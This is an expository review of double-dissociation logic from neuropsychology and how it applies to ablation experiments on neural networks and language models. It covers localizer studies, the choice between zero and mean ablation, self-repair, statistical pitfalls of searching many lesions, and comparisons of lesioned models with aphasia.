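Bullinaria and Chater concluded that, apart from artefacts in small networks, a double dissociation requires modularity. The title of Plaut's paper, *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, contradicts this, but Bullinaria argues that the simulations agree and that the disagreement is over what to call the two sites Plaut damaged. Both sites serve both kinds of word, so neither is a module in the usual sense. But the sites have different functions, and the two kinds of word depend on them to different degrees, so damage to each site produces the single dissociation that Bullinaria and Chater would expect.

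Psychologists have used the word "module" in incompatible ways. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defines a module as innate, hard-wired and closed to most outside information, while Max Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests that researchers might do better to avoid the word and describe what their models do.

Plaut's sites are not separable mechanisms as defined here, because reading either kind of word requires both sites. They are still distinct parts with distinct functions. The patients' scores are good evidence that reading concrete and abstract words makes different demands on the brain, but poor evidence that each kind of word has its own system.

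### Frequent irregular words

Bullinaria found an exception to his and Chater's conclusion in Virginia Marchman's 1993 model of the English past tense. In that model, irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones, the reverse of what Bullinaria and Chater would predict. But Marchman had shown the network irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Frequent training also helps an item survive damage, and Bullinaria argues that this effect outweighed the benefit of being regular.

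To see how regularity and frequency combine, Bullinaria trained networks on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When the irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, the two effects were closely balanced. Light damage then destroyed mostly regular items, and heavy damage mostly irregular ones.

That reversal alone could be a resource artefact. But removing hidden units and removing connections changed the scores at different rates. By choosing the right amount of each, Bullinaria obtained a true crossover in a network of 100 hidden units with no separate modules. The proof that a single resource can't produce a crossover still holds, because the two kinds of damage do not act as a single resource.

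The effect needs a careful balance between frequency and regularity, but this balance may occur naturally. Irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often, so the surviving ones are mostly frequent. Unless researchers match regular and irregular words for frequency, a double dissociation between them in a language model will be hard to interpret.

A network can also show both patterns without damage to any particular site. Davies describes simulations by Christopher Kello and colleagues that changed only the strength of the input to a network's hidden units. With weak input, the network did better on new items than on exceptions to the rules. Strengthening the input improved its performance on exceptions and worsened its performance on new items, until it did better on the exceptions.

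### Comparing the damage with what was there

Researchers can inspect an artificial network directly, so they can check whether a damaged part did what a dissociation suggests. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's string-copying task and disabled each of the 16 hidden units in turn. An average of 4.75 units per network impaired copying of the special strings more when disabled, and 3.90 impaired copying of the ordinary strings more. The others impaired both about equally or had no effect.

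They then examined one network in detail. Ten of its units represented single digits of the input, and disabling these mainly affected ordinary strings. Three units represented the special patterns, and disabling them mainly affected special strings. The remaining three had no interpretable role, and disabling them did little or no harm. In this network, the double dissociation reflected a real division of labour that had emerged during training.

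In a second task, the errors were a less reliable guide to what each unit did. Medler and colleagues trained a network with nine hidden units to classify logical arguments containing phrases such as "if … then" and "not both … and". Disabling one unit caused 192 errors, all on the "not both" arguments. Disabling another also caused 192 errors, all on the "if … then" arguments. But the second unit responded to "not both" arguments too, so the errors alone would wrongly suggest that each unit handled only one kind of argument. Disabling the second unit caused no errors on the "not both" arguments, perhaps because other units carried enough of the same information.

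Medler and colleagues conclude that a double dissociation requires some specialization inside the network, but that inferring the specialization from the errors alone can give a wrong description of it. The networks they compared in detail used an unusual type of unit that responds most strongly to a middle range of input. In a network with conventional units, a unit's degree of specialization explained 13% of the variation in the number of errors, compared with 81% for the unusual type. Both figures come from single networks with nine units, so the difference is only suggestive. All these networks were small enough for individual units to act as the miniature modules that Bullinaria warns about.

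### Unusual lesions and selected patients

Juola and Plunkett (1998) offered a harsher critique in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to produce the plurals of English nouns and the past tenses of verbs. They then damaged it 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3% of the connections from the same intact network.

Although all the lesions were equally severe, their effects varied widely. Scores on each type of word formed a rough bell curve, with moderate losses in most cases and slight or severe losses in a few. The scores for different types of word were correlated, but not perfectly, so some lesions spared regular verbs and badly damaged irregular nouns, and others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett argue that such double dissociations are just the extremes of ordinary variation. They compare the lesions to head injuries in a hospital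 emergency ward, most of which produce no interesting pattern of symptoms, while the few that do are reported in journals.

Part of the variation comes from the small number of irregular nouns. The intact network got only 20 of the 26 right, so each of those nouns that a lesioned network got wrong lowered its score by five points. But the argument doesn't depend on this, because two lesions of the same size can destroy different connections and have quite different effects.

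Davies discusses a larger version of this experiment, by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, with 13,720 random lesions that each removed 1% of the connections. They counted a type of word as intact if the network kept at least 95% of its original score, and as impaired if it kept no more than 50%. By that standard, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, but only one did the reverse. If we pick two lesions at random, the probability that they form a double dissociation is therefore:

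2 × (126 ÷ 13,720) × (1 ÷ 13,720) = about 1.3 in a million

So a single mechanism can produce the pattern, but very rarely does. Plunkett and Bandelow's single-route network lost irregular verbs far more often than regular ones. They add that this imbalance is informative, since a system with two routes might be expected to lose each about equally often. Researchers should therefore report how often each half of a double dissociation occurs, as well as the best example of each.

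Van Orden, Pennington and Stone, whose critique Davies lists among the influential ones, object to how psychologists choose their patients. They argue that the search for dissociations assumes from the start that the mind has modules, and that supporters of rival theories disagree about which patients are "pure" cases of a disorder. When a patient doesn't fit, a theorist can add a new reason to exclude them and look for a purer case. The list of exclusions grows, each new pure case suggests another division, and theorists never settle on a fixed set of modules. Van Orden and colleagues illustrate this with the dissociation between reading disorders, which is usually considered a model example of the method.

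The objection is strongest when researchers choose the exclusions after seeing the scores, because they can then keep looking until they find what they expected. It is weaker if they set the criteria in advance and report the cases they exclude.

### Davies's defence

Davies accepts that all these simulations are possible explanations of double dissociations, but denies that they refute the method. They would refute it only if psychologists had claimed that a double dissociation logically entails separate modules, and it is hard to find any who clearly did. Scientists choose the best available explanation by considering how probable each one is and how much it would explain, rather than by deducing a theory from their data.

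On this view, the simulations matter because they provide more explanations to compare. When theories were only diagrams of boxes and arrows, there was no serious alternative to a diagram with separate boxes for the two tasks. Working models provided some. In the "triangle" model of reading, a direct route from spelling to sound can learn to read every kind of word, while a route through meaning helps mainly with irregular words. Damage to the route through meaning causes errors on words the direct route has not learned, which may explain patients like KT.

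Researchers can't use the double dissociation to choose between the triangle model and the two-route theory, so they need other evidence. The triangle model explains why people who lose the meanings of words often misread irregular ones, but some patients lose the meanings and still read irregular words normally. Supporters reply that in these patients the direct route had learned more before the illness. Coltheart objects that this is circular, because nobody knows how the route worked beforehand. In a language model, researchers can avoid this problem by testing the same component before they damage the network.

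*Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* (Machery, 2012) offers a more modest defence by comparing dissociations with the main alternative, brain imaging. Neuroscientists often infer that two tasks use different processes because the tasks activate different brain areas. Machery argues that these inferences are weaker than inferences from dissociations. But Chater holds that many of the same objections apply to both kinds of inference, since two tasks may share most of their machinery and still activate different areas.

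A good reason to side with Machery is that damage tests whether a task needs a region, whereas activity in the region may play no part in the task. Dai and Fan, for example, could read running counts from a model, but those counts hardly affected its answers. But Machery only compares the two kinds of evidence, which leaves open how strong the evidence from a dissociation is.

### Turning the evidence into odds

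Davies measures that strength with Bayes' theorem, which gives the odds of one explanation against another:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the pattern if the mechanisms are separate ÷ probability of the pattern if they are shared)

Suppose that before the experiment we think separate and shared mechanisms are equally likely, and that a double dissociation would appear with probability 0.8 if the mechanisms were separate and 0.2 if they were shared. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so observing a double dissociation raises the odds of separate mechanisms from 1:1 to 4:1, and their probability from 50% to 80%. If earlier evidence had put the odds at 1:9, the same result would raise them only to 4:9, and a shared mechanism would still be more likely.

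Davies uses an imaginary brain with two locations to show that knowing where the damage is can strengthen the evidence. If there is a single mechanism, it is spread over the whole brain, and the probability of a double dissociation is 0.001 wherever the damage is. If there are separate mechanisms, they are equally likely to be spread out in the same way or to occupy one location each. When they are spread out, the probability is again 0.001. When they occupy one location each, it is 0.1 if the two patients have damage in different places and 0 if they have it in the same place.

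When nobody knows where the damage is, the average probability under separate mechanisms is 0.0255, which is 25.5 times the probability under a single mechanism. Once we learn that the patients have damage in different places, it rises to 0.0505, or 50.5 times. The extra support would disappear if the two mechanisms were as likely as not to have swapped places in one of the patients. Such a swap can't happen when researchers ablate two components of the same language model.

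### The cost of searching

The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 apply only if the researchers chose two ablations in advance and tested only those. They may instead have tried many ablations until the pattern appeared. Suppose such a search would find the pattern with probability 0.7 even if the mechanism were shared. If the probability under separate mechanisms is still 0.8, the new odds are only 8 to 7 in favor of separate mechanisms, a probability of 53%. The search would raise the 0.8 too, but to no more than 1, so the odds can't exceed 10 to 7 and the pattern is very weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

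It doesn't take a long search to do this. If each attempt is independent and the probabilities for a single attempt are 0.8 and 0.2, the chance of finding the pattern at least once changes as follows:

| Attempts | If mechanisms are separate | If they are shared | Odds, starting from 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | almost 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 to 1 |
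| 10 | almost 1 | 0.89 | 1.1 to 1 |

Real ablations often overlap, so ten of them may amount to fewer than ten independent attempts. But researchers can run thousands of ablations on a language model, so even a very rare pattern is likely to turn up. Plunkett and Bandelow's network has only one route, yet the rarer half of the double dissociation occurred once in 13,720 lesions. At that rate, another 13,720 lesions would have a 63% chance of producing at least one more example.

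Testing the chosen ablation on new questions is worthwhile because it shows whether the scores were a fluke of the particular questions, but it can't rule out a shared mechanism. If an ablation of a shared mechanism happens to harm one task more than the other, it will do so again on new questions of the same kind.

Ordinary significance tests can also mislead. Bullinaria and Chater gave 10,000 networks random connections and compared their errors on ordinary and special strings. About ten networks should have shown a difference at the 0.001 level on a standard test, but 293 did. With a different rule for dividing the strings, far fewer did than expected. The test treats errors on different strings as independent, but they may not be when the same connections produce them all.

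For a better comparison, researchers can ablate many random sets of components of the same size in the same network, run the same search on them, and count how often it produces an equally strong double dissociation. This count directly estimates how easily the pattern arises by chance. Juola and Plunkett, despite their scepticism, see it as an advantage of artificial networks that researchers can damage the same one repeatedly until they know what is typical. Researchers can also choose the components beforehand using other evidence, such as what they do in the intact model, so that there is no search to correct for.

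Even with a fair estimate of chance, the odds apply only to the explanations included in the calculation. The probability of 0.2 was for a fully shared mechanism. If the tasks share almost everything but each has one small part of its own, as in Chater's examples, an ablation aimed at those parts might produce the pattern with probability 0.8, the same as if the tasks used wholly separate mechanisms. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations is then 1, so the double dissociation gives no reason to prefer either.

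## Disabling parts of a language model

Choosing the components in advance avoids a long search, but some ablation methods harm performance on tasks that don't depend on the disabled component. The rest of the network may also compensate for the loss so well that an important component looks useless.

### The procedure

An ablation experiment has five steps:

1. Choose what to disable: weights (the strengths of single connections), neurons, attention heads or whole layers.
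2. Choose what to put in its place: zero, the component's average activity, or its activity on another input.
3. Test the damaged model on the target task and on control tasks that the damage should spare.
4. Repeat the test with random sets of components of the same size.
5. Repeat the experiment on other models.

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, about 1,000 attention heads, about 459,000 neurons and 8 billion weights. Ablating smaller units is more precise, but removing just one rarely has much effect, so researchers ablate them in large sets and need a rule for choosing the set.

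*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes ablating individual weights. Zeroing the top 1% of weights in a "core" region that served several languages worsened the model's predictions of text by several orders of magnitude. Zeroing weights that mattered mainly for one language did more selective harm. The first result reveals little about language in particular, because a model that can no longer predict text will fail at everything.

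*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 neurons that it had linked to grammar, 1.1% of the model's total. The next word then changed its part of speech in 41.2% of cases. This is not necessarily an error, since many sentences can continue with either a verb or an adverb. As a well-chosen control, the paper also disabled random neurons, matching the number of grammar neurons in each layer. Damage to an early layer affects all the later ones, so random neurons from other layers would have been a poor comparison.

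Repeating an ablation experiment across models can show that only half of an apparent double dissociation is reliable. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models by ablating neurons that seemed selective for Chinese or for English. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating the English neurons had no reliable selective effect in 12 of them. The sum of the two effects was still significantly positive in all 17, so reporting only the sum would have suggested a double dissociation in every model. The details depended on how the researchers measured a neuron's importance.

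### Zero, average or borrowed activity

Zero is not a neutral value for a neuron whose activity is normally far from zero. Suppose that a neuron's activity is 10.2 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9.8 when it is singular. All its information lies in that small difference, and during training the later layers have adjusted to a value of about 10. Two of the model's preferences depend on the neuron:

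margin for *are* over *is* = 5 × (activity − 10)

margin for *Paris* over *Rome* = 3 + 0.5 × (activity − 10)

The second margin applies when someone asks for the capital of France. A model with a positive margin gives the right answer, provided that the subject in the first case is plural. If the neuron's normal activity is 10.2 in both cases, the three ways of disabling it have these effects:

| Treatment | Activity | *are* over *is* | *Paris* over *Rome* |
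|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Zero | 0 | −50 | −2 |
| Average activity | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Activity from a singular sentence | 9.8 | −1 | 2.9 |

Setting a neuron that contributes to grammar to zero makes the model get the capital of France wrong, even though the neuron carries no information about capitals. Replacing the neuron's activity with its average removes its contribution to grammar without affecting the answer about the capital. Using the neuron's activity from a singular sentence also leaves that answer unchanged, but it supplies the wrong grammatical signal instead of removing the signal.

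Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that researchers who zero a unit cannot tell whether performance fell because the unit was important or because zeroing gave the network values it never normally receives. Replacing the unit's activity with an average is safer, but an average over many inputs may still be a pattern that no real input produces. Activity borrowed from another input is realistic, at least for the component itself, but the result depends on which input it came from, so researchers should borrow from several. Hanna and colleagues knew of no similar technique for weights, which makes ablations of weights harder to interpret.

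Ahmad and colleagues put all three methods on one scale, which they call the dose. At a dose of 1 the component has its normal activity, at 0 it carries no signal about which of two contrasting inputs the model received, and at −1 it carries the signal of the other input:

dose = 2 × (midpoint of the two activities − new activity) ÷ (activity on the other input − activity on this input)

In the example, the midpoint is 10 and the divisor is 9.8 − 10.2 = −0.4. Substituting the average gives a dose of 0 and borrowing gives −1, but zeroing gives 2 × 10 ÷ −0.4 = −50. Ahmad and colleagues could confirm only for doses between −1 and 1 that later components respond proportionally. Zeroing also gives a different dose for each pair of inputs. Two studies that ablate the same neuron may therefore be quite different experiments.

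### The search for a language network

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of non-words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied this test, called a localizer, to 18 language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words.

Their units were the numbers in each layer's output. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token position has 131,072 such units. For each unit, the researchers subtracted its average activity on non-words from its average activity on sentences, then divided the result by the standard error of that difference. The resulting t-value is high when a unit is reliably more active on sentences. The 1% of units with the highest t-values formed the model's "language network".

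They then ablated these units in ten models and tested grammar and general language understanding on three benchmarks. For comparison they ablated three random sets of the same size, drawn from the remaining units. The table gives average scores across the three benchmarks for four of the models and for all ten together:

| Model | Intact | Language units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
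| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 77.7 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Average of all ten models | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

On a benchmark where a model must prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair, Gemma-2B's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 51.6%, barely better than guessing. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the damaged Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word *fool*. When random units were ablated instead, it finished the sentence as usual.

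In all ten models, the selected units mattered far more than typical ones. But this does not show a dissociation, because all three benchmarks test language and no other ability was shown to survive. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the damaged models cannot understand their input, and so cannot do any task given to them in words. The units responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, but a model may still need them for arithmetic even if they are less active during it.

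### Reasoning and social tasks

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that serve demanding reasoning and units that serve social reasoning. The reasoning localizer compared 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones. The social localizer compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps. The results were much less consistent. The researchers counted three of ten models as showing specialisation for reasoning and four of ten for social tasks.

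In mathematics, ablating the selected units reduced Phi-3.5-Mini's score from 40.3% to 32.1%, while ablating random units raised it slightly to 41.6%. In Qwen2.5-3B, the selected units were no more important than random ones. Ablating the selected units reduced the score from 48.8% to 39.8%, and ablating random units reduced it to 39.4%.

In the social test, the model has to predict where a character will look for an object that someone has moved. The right answer is the old location if the character missed the move (a false belief) and the new location if the character saw it (a true belief). Guessing between the two gives about 50% accuracy.

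| Model | Type of belief | Intact | Social units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | False | 79.2% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| | True | 65.8% | 62.0% | 68.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | False | 50.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| | True | 86.4% | 98.5% | 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | False | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% |
| | True | 59.4% | 56.6% | 60.1% |

AlKhamissi and colleagues see specialisation in several models, including Mistral-7B. Ablating 1% of that model's units lowered its score on 231 false-belief questions by only 5.5 points more when the units were the selected ones than when they were random. When the researchers ablated 2%, the gap grew to 26 points, which is much stronger evidence. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating random units did far more harm than ablating the selected ones.

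After it was damaged, Phi-3.5-Mini scored far below chance on questions about false beliefs but improved on questions about true beliefs. It was probably naming the object's current location in both cases. Random damage had the same effect. A researcher who tested only false beliefs might have mistaken this for a severe loss of social reasoning.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, August 2025) tested the same two localizers more thoroughly. Two of the four researchers, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, had worked on the original study. The team used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters, and three benchmarks for each ability. In each model, they zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t-values, the 1% with the lowest, and 15 random sets.

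Zeroing the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls on any benchmark. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the bottom units did significantly more harm than zeroing the top ones. On all three social benchmarks, zeroing the units selected by the arithmetic localizer did more harm than zeroing those selected by the social localizer.

The bottom units are an imperfect control. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active, but a very low t-value means that a unit is reliably more active in the control condition, such as during easy arithmetic. Such a unit could well matter for mathematics. This objection doesn't apply to the random sets or to the comparison between localizers, so the study is still strong evidence against the two localizers it tested, which did not include the language localizer.

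Part of the trouble may be that a ranking always has a top 1%, even when no unit serves the ability being studied. With ten stories in each condition and around 100,000 units to rank, many units will get high t-values by chance. Researchers can check for this by running the localizer separately on each half of the material and seeing whether it selects the same units.

### A few very active units

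Hanna and colleagues think AlKhamissi and colleagues' language result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the damaged models failed at everything, not just language. Some neurons in language models are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer. Even rounding their values can be disastrous for a model, and zeroing them is worse. Hanna and colleagues argue that a localizer that compares levels of activity will tend to pick these neurons because their activity is high in general.

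High activity alone doesn't put a unit in the top 1%, because multiplying a unit's activity by 20 also multiplies its variability by 20, leaving its t-value unchanged. But if a very active unit does respond reliably to sentences, the localizer will select it, and zeroing it may cause harm unrelated to that response.

Comparing the effect of disabling a selected set of units with that of disabling random sets of the same size is a weak control when only a few units are critical. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that altering a handful of neurons can cripple a model's language ability, and for some passages of text it identified only three critical neurons in a model with 70 billion parameters. If a model has three such units, a random 1% of its units will include at least one of them only 3% of the time, and three random sets will all miss them 91% of the time. Disabling the random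 sets would then seem harmless, and a selected set that contained the three critical units would look special even if none of its other units mattered.

AlKhamissi and colleagues' results give some support to the objection that a few critical units cause most of the damage. In Gemma-2B, ablating the top 46 units caused more than three-quarters as much damage as ablating the top 368. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, ablating the top 163 units caused less than a tenth as much damage as ablating the top 1%, so a few critical units are a poor explanation there. Even in Gemma-2B, the concentrated damage is not conclusive, because a small network that did serve language would also produce it.

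There seems to be no direct reply to Hanna and colleagues, but a later study that Tuckute worked on includes relevant controls. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences to select units for 67 points of English grammar in seven models. They used half of the sentences to select units and the other half to measure accuracy. Zeroing the selected 1% of units reduced accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model.

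They also took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and ran the localizer on two separate halves of the data. If the localizer favoured the same few very active units whatever the comparison, the two selections should have overlapped heavily. They shared 1.03% of their units, almost exactly what chance predicts, whereas the real labels gave overlaps of 63% to 95%. Replacing the selected units' activity with its average, instead of zero, still did more harm than doing the same to random units.

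These controls address the objection fairly well for grammar, but not for the original language network. Sentences and non-words differ in many more ways than grammatical and ungrammatical sentences do, and some very active units may respond to those differences. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the original ablations, this time setting units to their average activity, leaving out the most active ones, and comparing the rest with random units of similar activity.

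### How other components make up the loss

An ablation can do too little harm as well as too much, because the model can compensate for the damage, as it does in the Mary-and-John task. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named one form of it after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

One study tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In each run, the researchers ablated one layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They compared the layer's direct effect, which is what it adds directly to the score of an answer, with its total effect, which is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large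 because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

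Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They did not identify what caused it in this model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair after ablating single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they measure self-repair as 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from word to word, and the score sometimes rose after an ablation.

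They estimate that perhaps 30% of self-repair needs no response from any other component. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides its internal numbers by a measure of their overall size. Ablating a head usually shrinks this divisor, which enlarges everything that remains:

change in score = (old divisor ÷ new divisor − 1) × original score + (old divisor ÷ new divisor) × change in the head's direct effect

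Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the old divisor is 1.02 times the new one. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the loss. How often the divisor shrinks depends on the method of ablation. Rushing and Nanda examined one head on the words where it helped most. Replacing its activity with borrowed activity shrank the divisor 91% of the time, replacing it with average activity did so 99% of the time, and zeroing it did so every time.

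### Compensation and model size

Newer work suggests that larger models compensate less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the Mary-and-John task in six Pythia models, which differ in size but trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers ablated the heads that retrieve the right name, and accounted for the result as follows:

loss in the final margin = contribution removed − relief from suppression − response of other components − effect of the divisor

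Relief from suppression comes from heads that lower the leading name's score less after the damage. These heads resemble Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights. When Gupta and colleagues removed a contribution of 0.5, the 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it and slightly more, while the 12-billion-parameter model was left with a loss of about 0.38. One reason is that suppression lowered the margin by about 1.1 in the intact small model but only 0.2 in the intact large one, so the large model had much less suppression to relieve.

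The larger models still had useful backups. To show this, Gupta and colleagues held selected heads at their normal output so that they could not respond to a somewhat larger ablation:

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Loss when other heads can respond | Loss with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

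The negative loss means that the small model's preference for the right name grew slightly after the ablation. An ordinary ablation would have suggested that the model's retrieval heads contribute nothing. The trend with size comes from one simple task and models much smaller than today's largest, so it doesn't justify skipping the check in a large model.

Gong and colleagues offer a method for finding previously unidentified backups. They measure how much ablating each component harms the intact model, repeat the measurement after removing the main heads, and rank components by the increase in harm. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at picking out the eight known backups in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets whose removal did about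 as much damage as removing the main heads. Matching the damage is a stricter control than matching only the number of components. Removing these sets did not expose the backups (the score was 0.40), so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

Self-repair strains subtractivity, and it can also produce misleading dissociations. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the margin in each of two tasks, spelling and counting, and a backup restores 1.8 points in spelling but none in counting. Ablating the head lowers the margin by 0.2 points in spelling and 2 in counting. The head then appears to serve only counting, although the intact model used it equally for both. Holding the backup at its normal output would reveal the full loss of 2 points in each task.

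Holding later components at their normal outputs can also hide a component's importance, because some components work mainly by supplying information to later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, so ablating an early layer while holding every later component will seem to do almost nothing. It is therefore best to run the experiment both with and without holding later components.

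### Warning signs and controls

| Warning sign | Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks get worse, including the control tasks | The damage has broken the model in general | Ablate fewer units and look for a level at which the control tasks survive |
| Zeroing has a large effect but substituting the average does not | The unit's normal activity is far from zero | Use average activity, or borrow activity from several other inputs |
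| A handful of units causes most of the damage | The selected set includes unusually active or critical units | Ablate those units alone, then the others without them, and compare with random units of similar activity |
| Random units do as much harm as the selected ones | The selection has not found units that the task especially needs | Use many random sets with the same number of units in each layer, and test the units selected for another task |
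| The selected units change when the test material changes | The selection reflects chance | Select on one half of the material and on the other, compare the two sets, and repeat with shuffled labels |
| A score falls below the level of guessing while the opposite kind of question improves | The damaged model prefers one answer | Report both kinds of question and how often the model gives each answer |
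| A combined score suggests a double dissociation | Only one of the two ablations was selective | Report the effect of each ablation on each task |
| The target task survives the ablation | Other components have compensated | Ablate likely backups as well, or hold them at their normal output |
| One task survives and another fails | Both use the component, but only one has a backup | Hold the backups at their normal output and test both tasks again |
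| The effect appears in only one model | It depends on that model's training or size | Repeat the experiment in other families and sizes, and report the models in which it fails |

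## Comparing damaged language models with people who have aphasia

Most of the ablation experiments described so far measured how often a damaged model fails, and few examined the kinds of errors it makes. Clinicians have a detailed vocabulary for describing such errors in people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases that often lack small grammatical words, but they understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but with little content and many wrong words, and they understand others poorly.

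In 2025 Chengcheng Wang and colleagues reported that damaged language models reproduce types of human aphasia, and an overlapping group led by Yifan Wang made a similar claim in 2026. If they are right, the parts of a model may divide up language processing somewhat as the parts of a brain do. Three later studies, all from 2026, reach different conclusions about how close the resemblance is.

### Deciding that a model resembles a patient

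*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes Chengcheng Wang and colleagues' method and repeats it on six models. The method zeroes the 1% of weights in one matrix that matter most for predicting the speech of healthy people. The damaged model then generates a story, and two measures of text similarity compare the story with transcripts from healthy speakers and four groups of patients. The method labels the lesion with whichever group the story resembles most.

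Any text, even gibberish, resembles one group more than the others. In the repetition, the measures matched a story by an undamaged model, Pythia-1.4B, to Broca's aphasia. They also matched 15 of 48 combined lesions to the intended type of aphasia. But a classifier trained to recognise machine failures, such as endless loops and stray brackets, labelled 35 of the 47 answers it could score as machine failures.

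### Symptoms after damage to attention and feed-forward layers

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, recorded individual symptoms instead of assigning each damaged model to a type. They used five models of about 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each layer of these models has seven weight matrices. The query, key, value and output matrices belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which positions an attention head draws information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it passes on. The gate, up and down matrices belong to the feed-forward network. Each lesion zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix.

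The damaged models answered 20 prompts, such as a request for a happy childhood memory or the question of whether babysitters watch babies. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marked each answer for 21 symptoms from the Text Aphasia Battery, a checklist based on a clinical test. This gave 112,426 scored outputs. A lesion's symptom profile is the list of rates at which the 21 symptoms appeared, and the distance between two profiles is:

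distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₁²)

Each d is the difference in the rate of one symptom, in percentage points. With model, layer and severity matched, the average profiles after attention damage and after feed-forward damage were 3.73 points apart. The gap was 8.05 points when the lesion removed the whole matrix.

Most of the individual differences were small, and only two of the eight largest were significant after correction for multiple tests. Answers with unclear meaning were 2.7 points more common after feed-forward damage than after attention damage, and false starts were 1.0 point more common. Roll and colleagues summarise attention damage as more harmful to fluency, but this fits their matched comparison poorly because false starts are a fluency symptom.

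A distance of 3.73 points is about what one step up in severity produces. A simple classifier was tested on lesions in a model left out of its training data, using each lesion's profile to predict whether the damage was to attention or feed-forward weights. It was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the two kinds of damage differ on average over many lesions, but the kind of damage can't reliably be identified from a single lesion's symptoms.

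Damaging the same percentage of weights also makes a much larger lesion in some matrices than in others. Across the first 13 layers of the Gemma model, the gate matrices hold 27 times as many weights as the key matrices. Roll and colleagues therefore paired attention and feed-forward lesions that changed the model's next-word predictions by the same amount, and the paired profiles still differed by a median of 28 points. This figure is not directly comparable with 3.73, because it compares single lesions, which differ a good deal by chance. In a smaller check with another scorer, damaging the same component with different random seeds gave profiles 13.5 points apart, while damaging the key matrix gave a profile 17.3 points from that of a damaged feed-forward matrix. The difference between the two kinds of damage is probably real but small.

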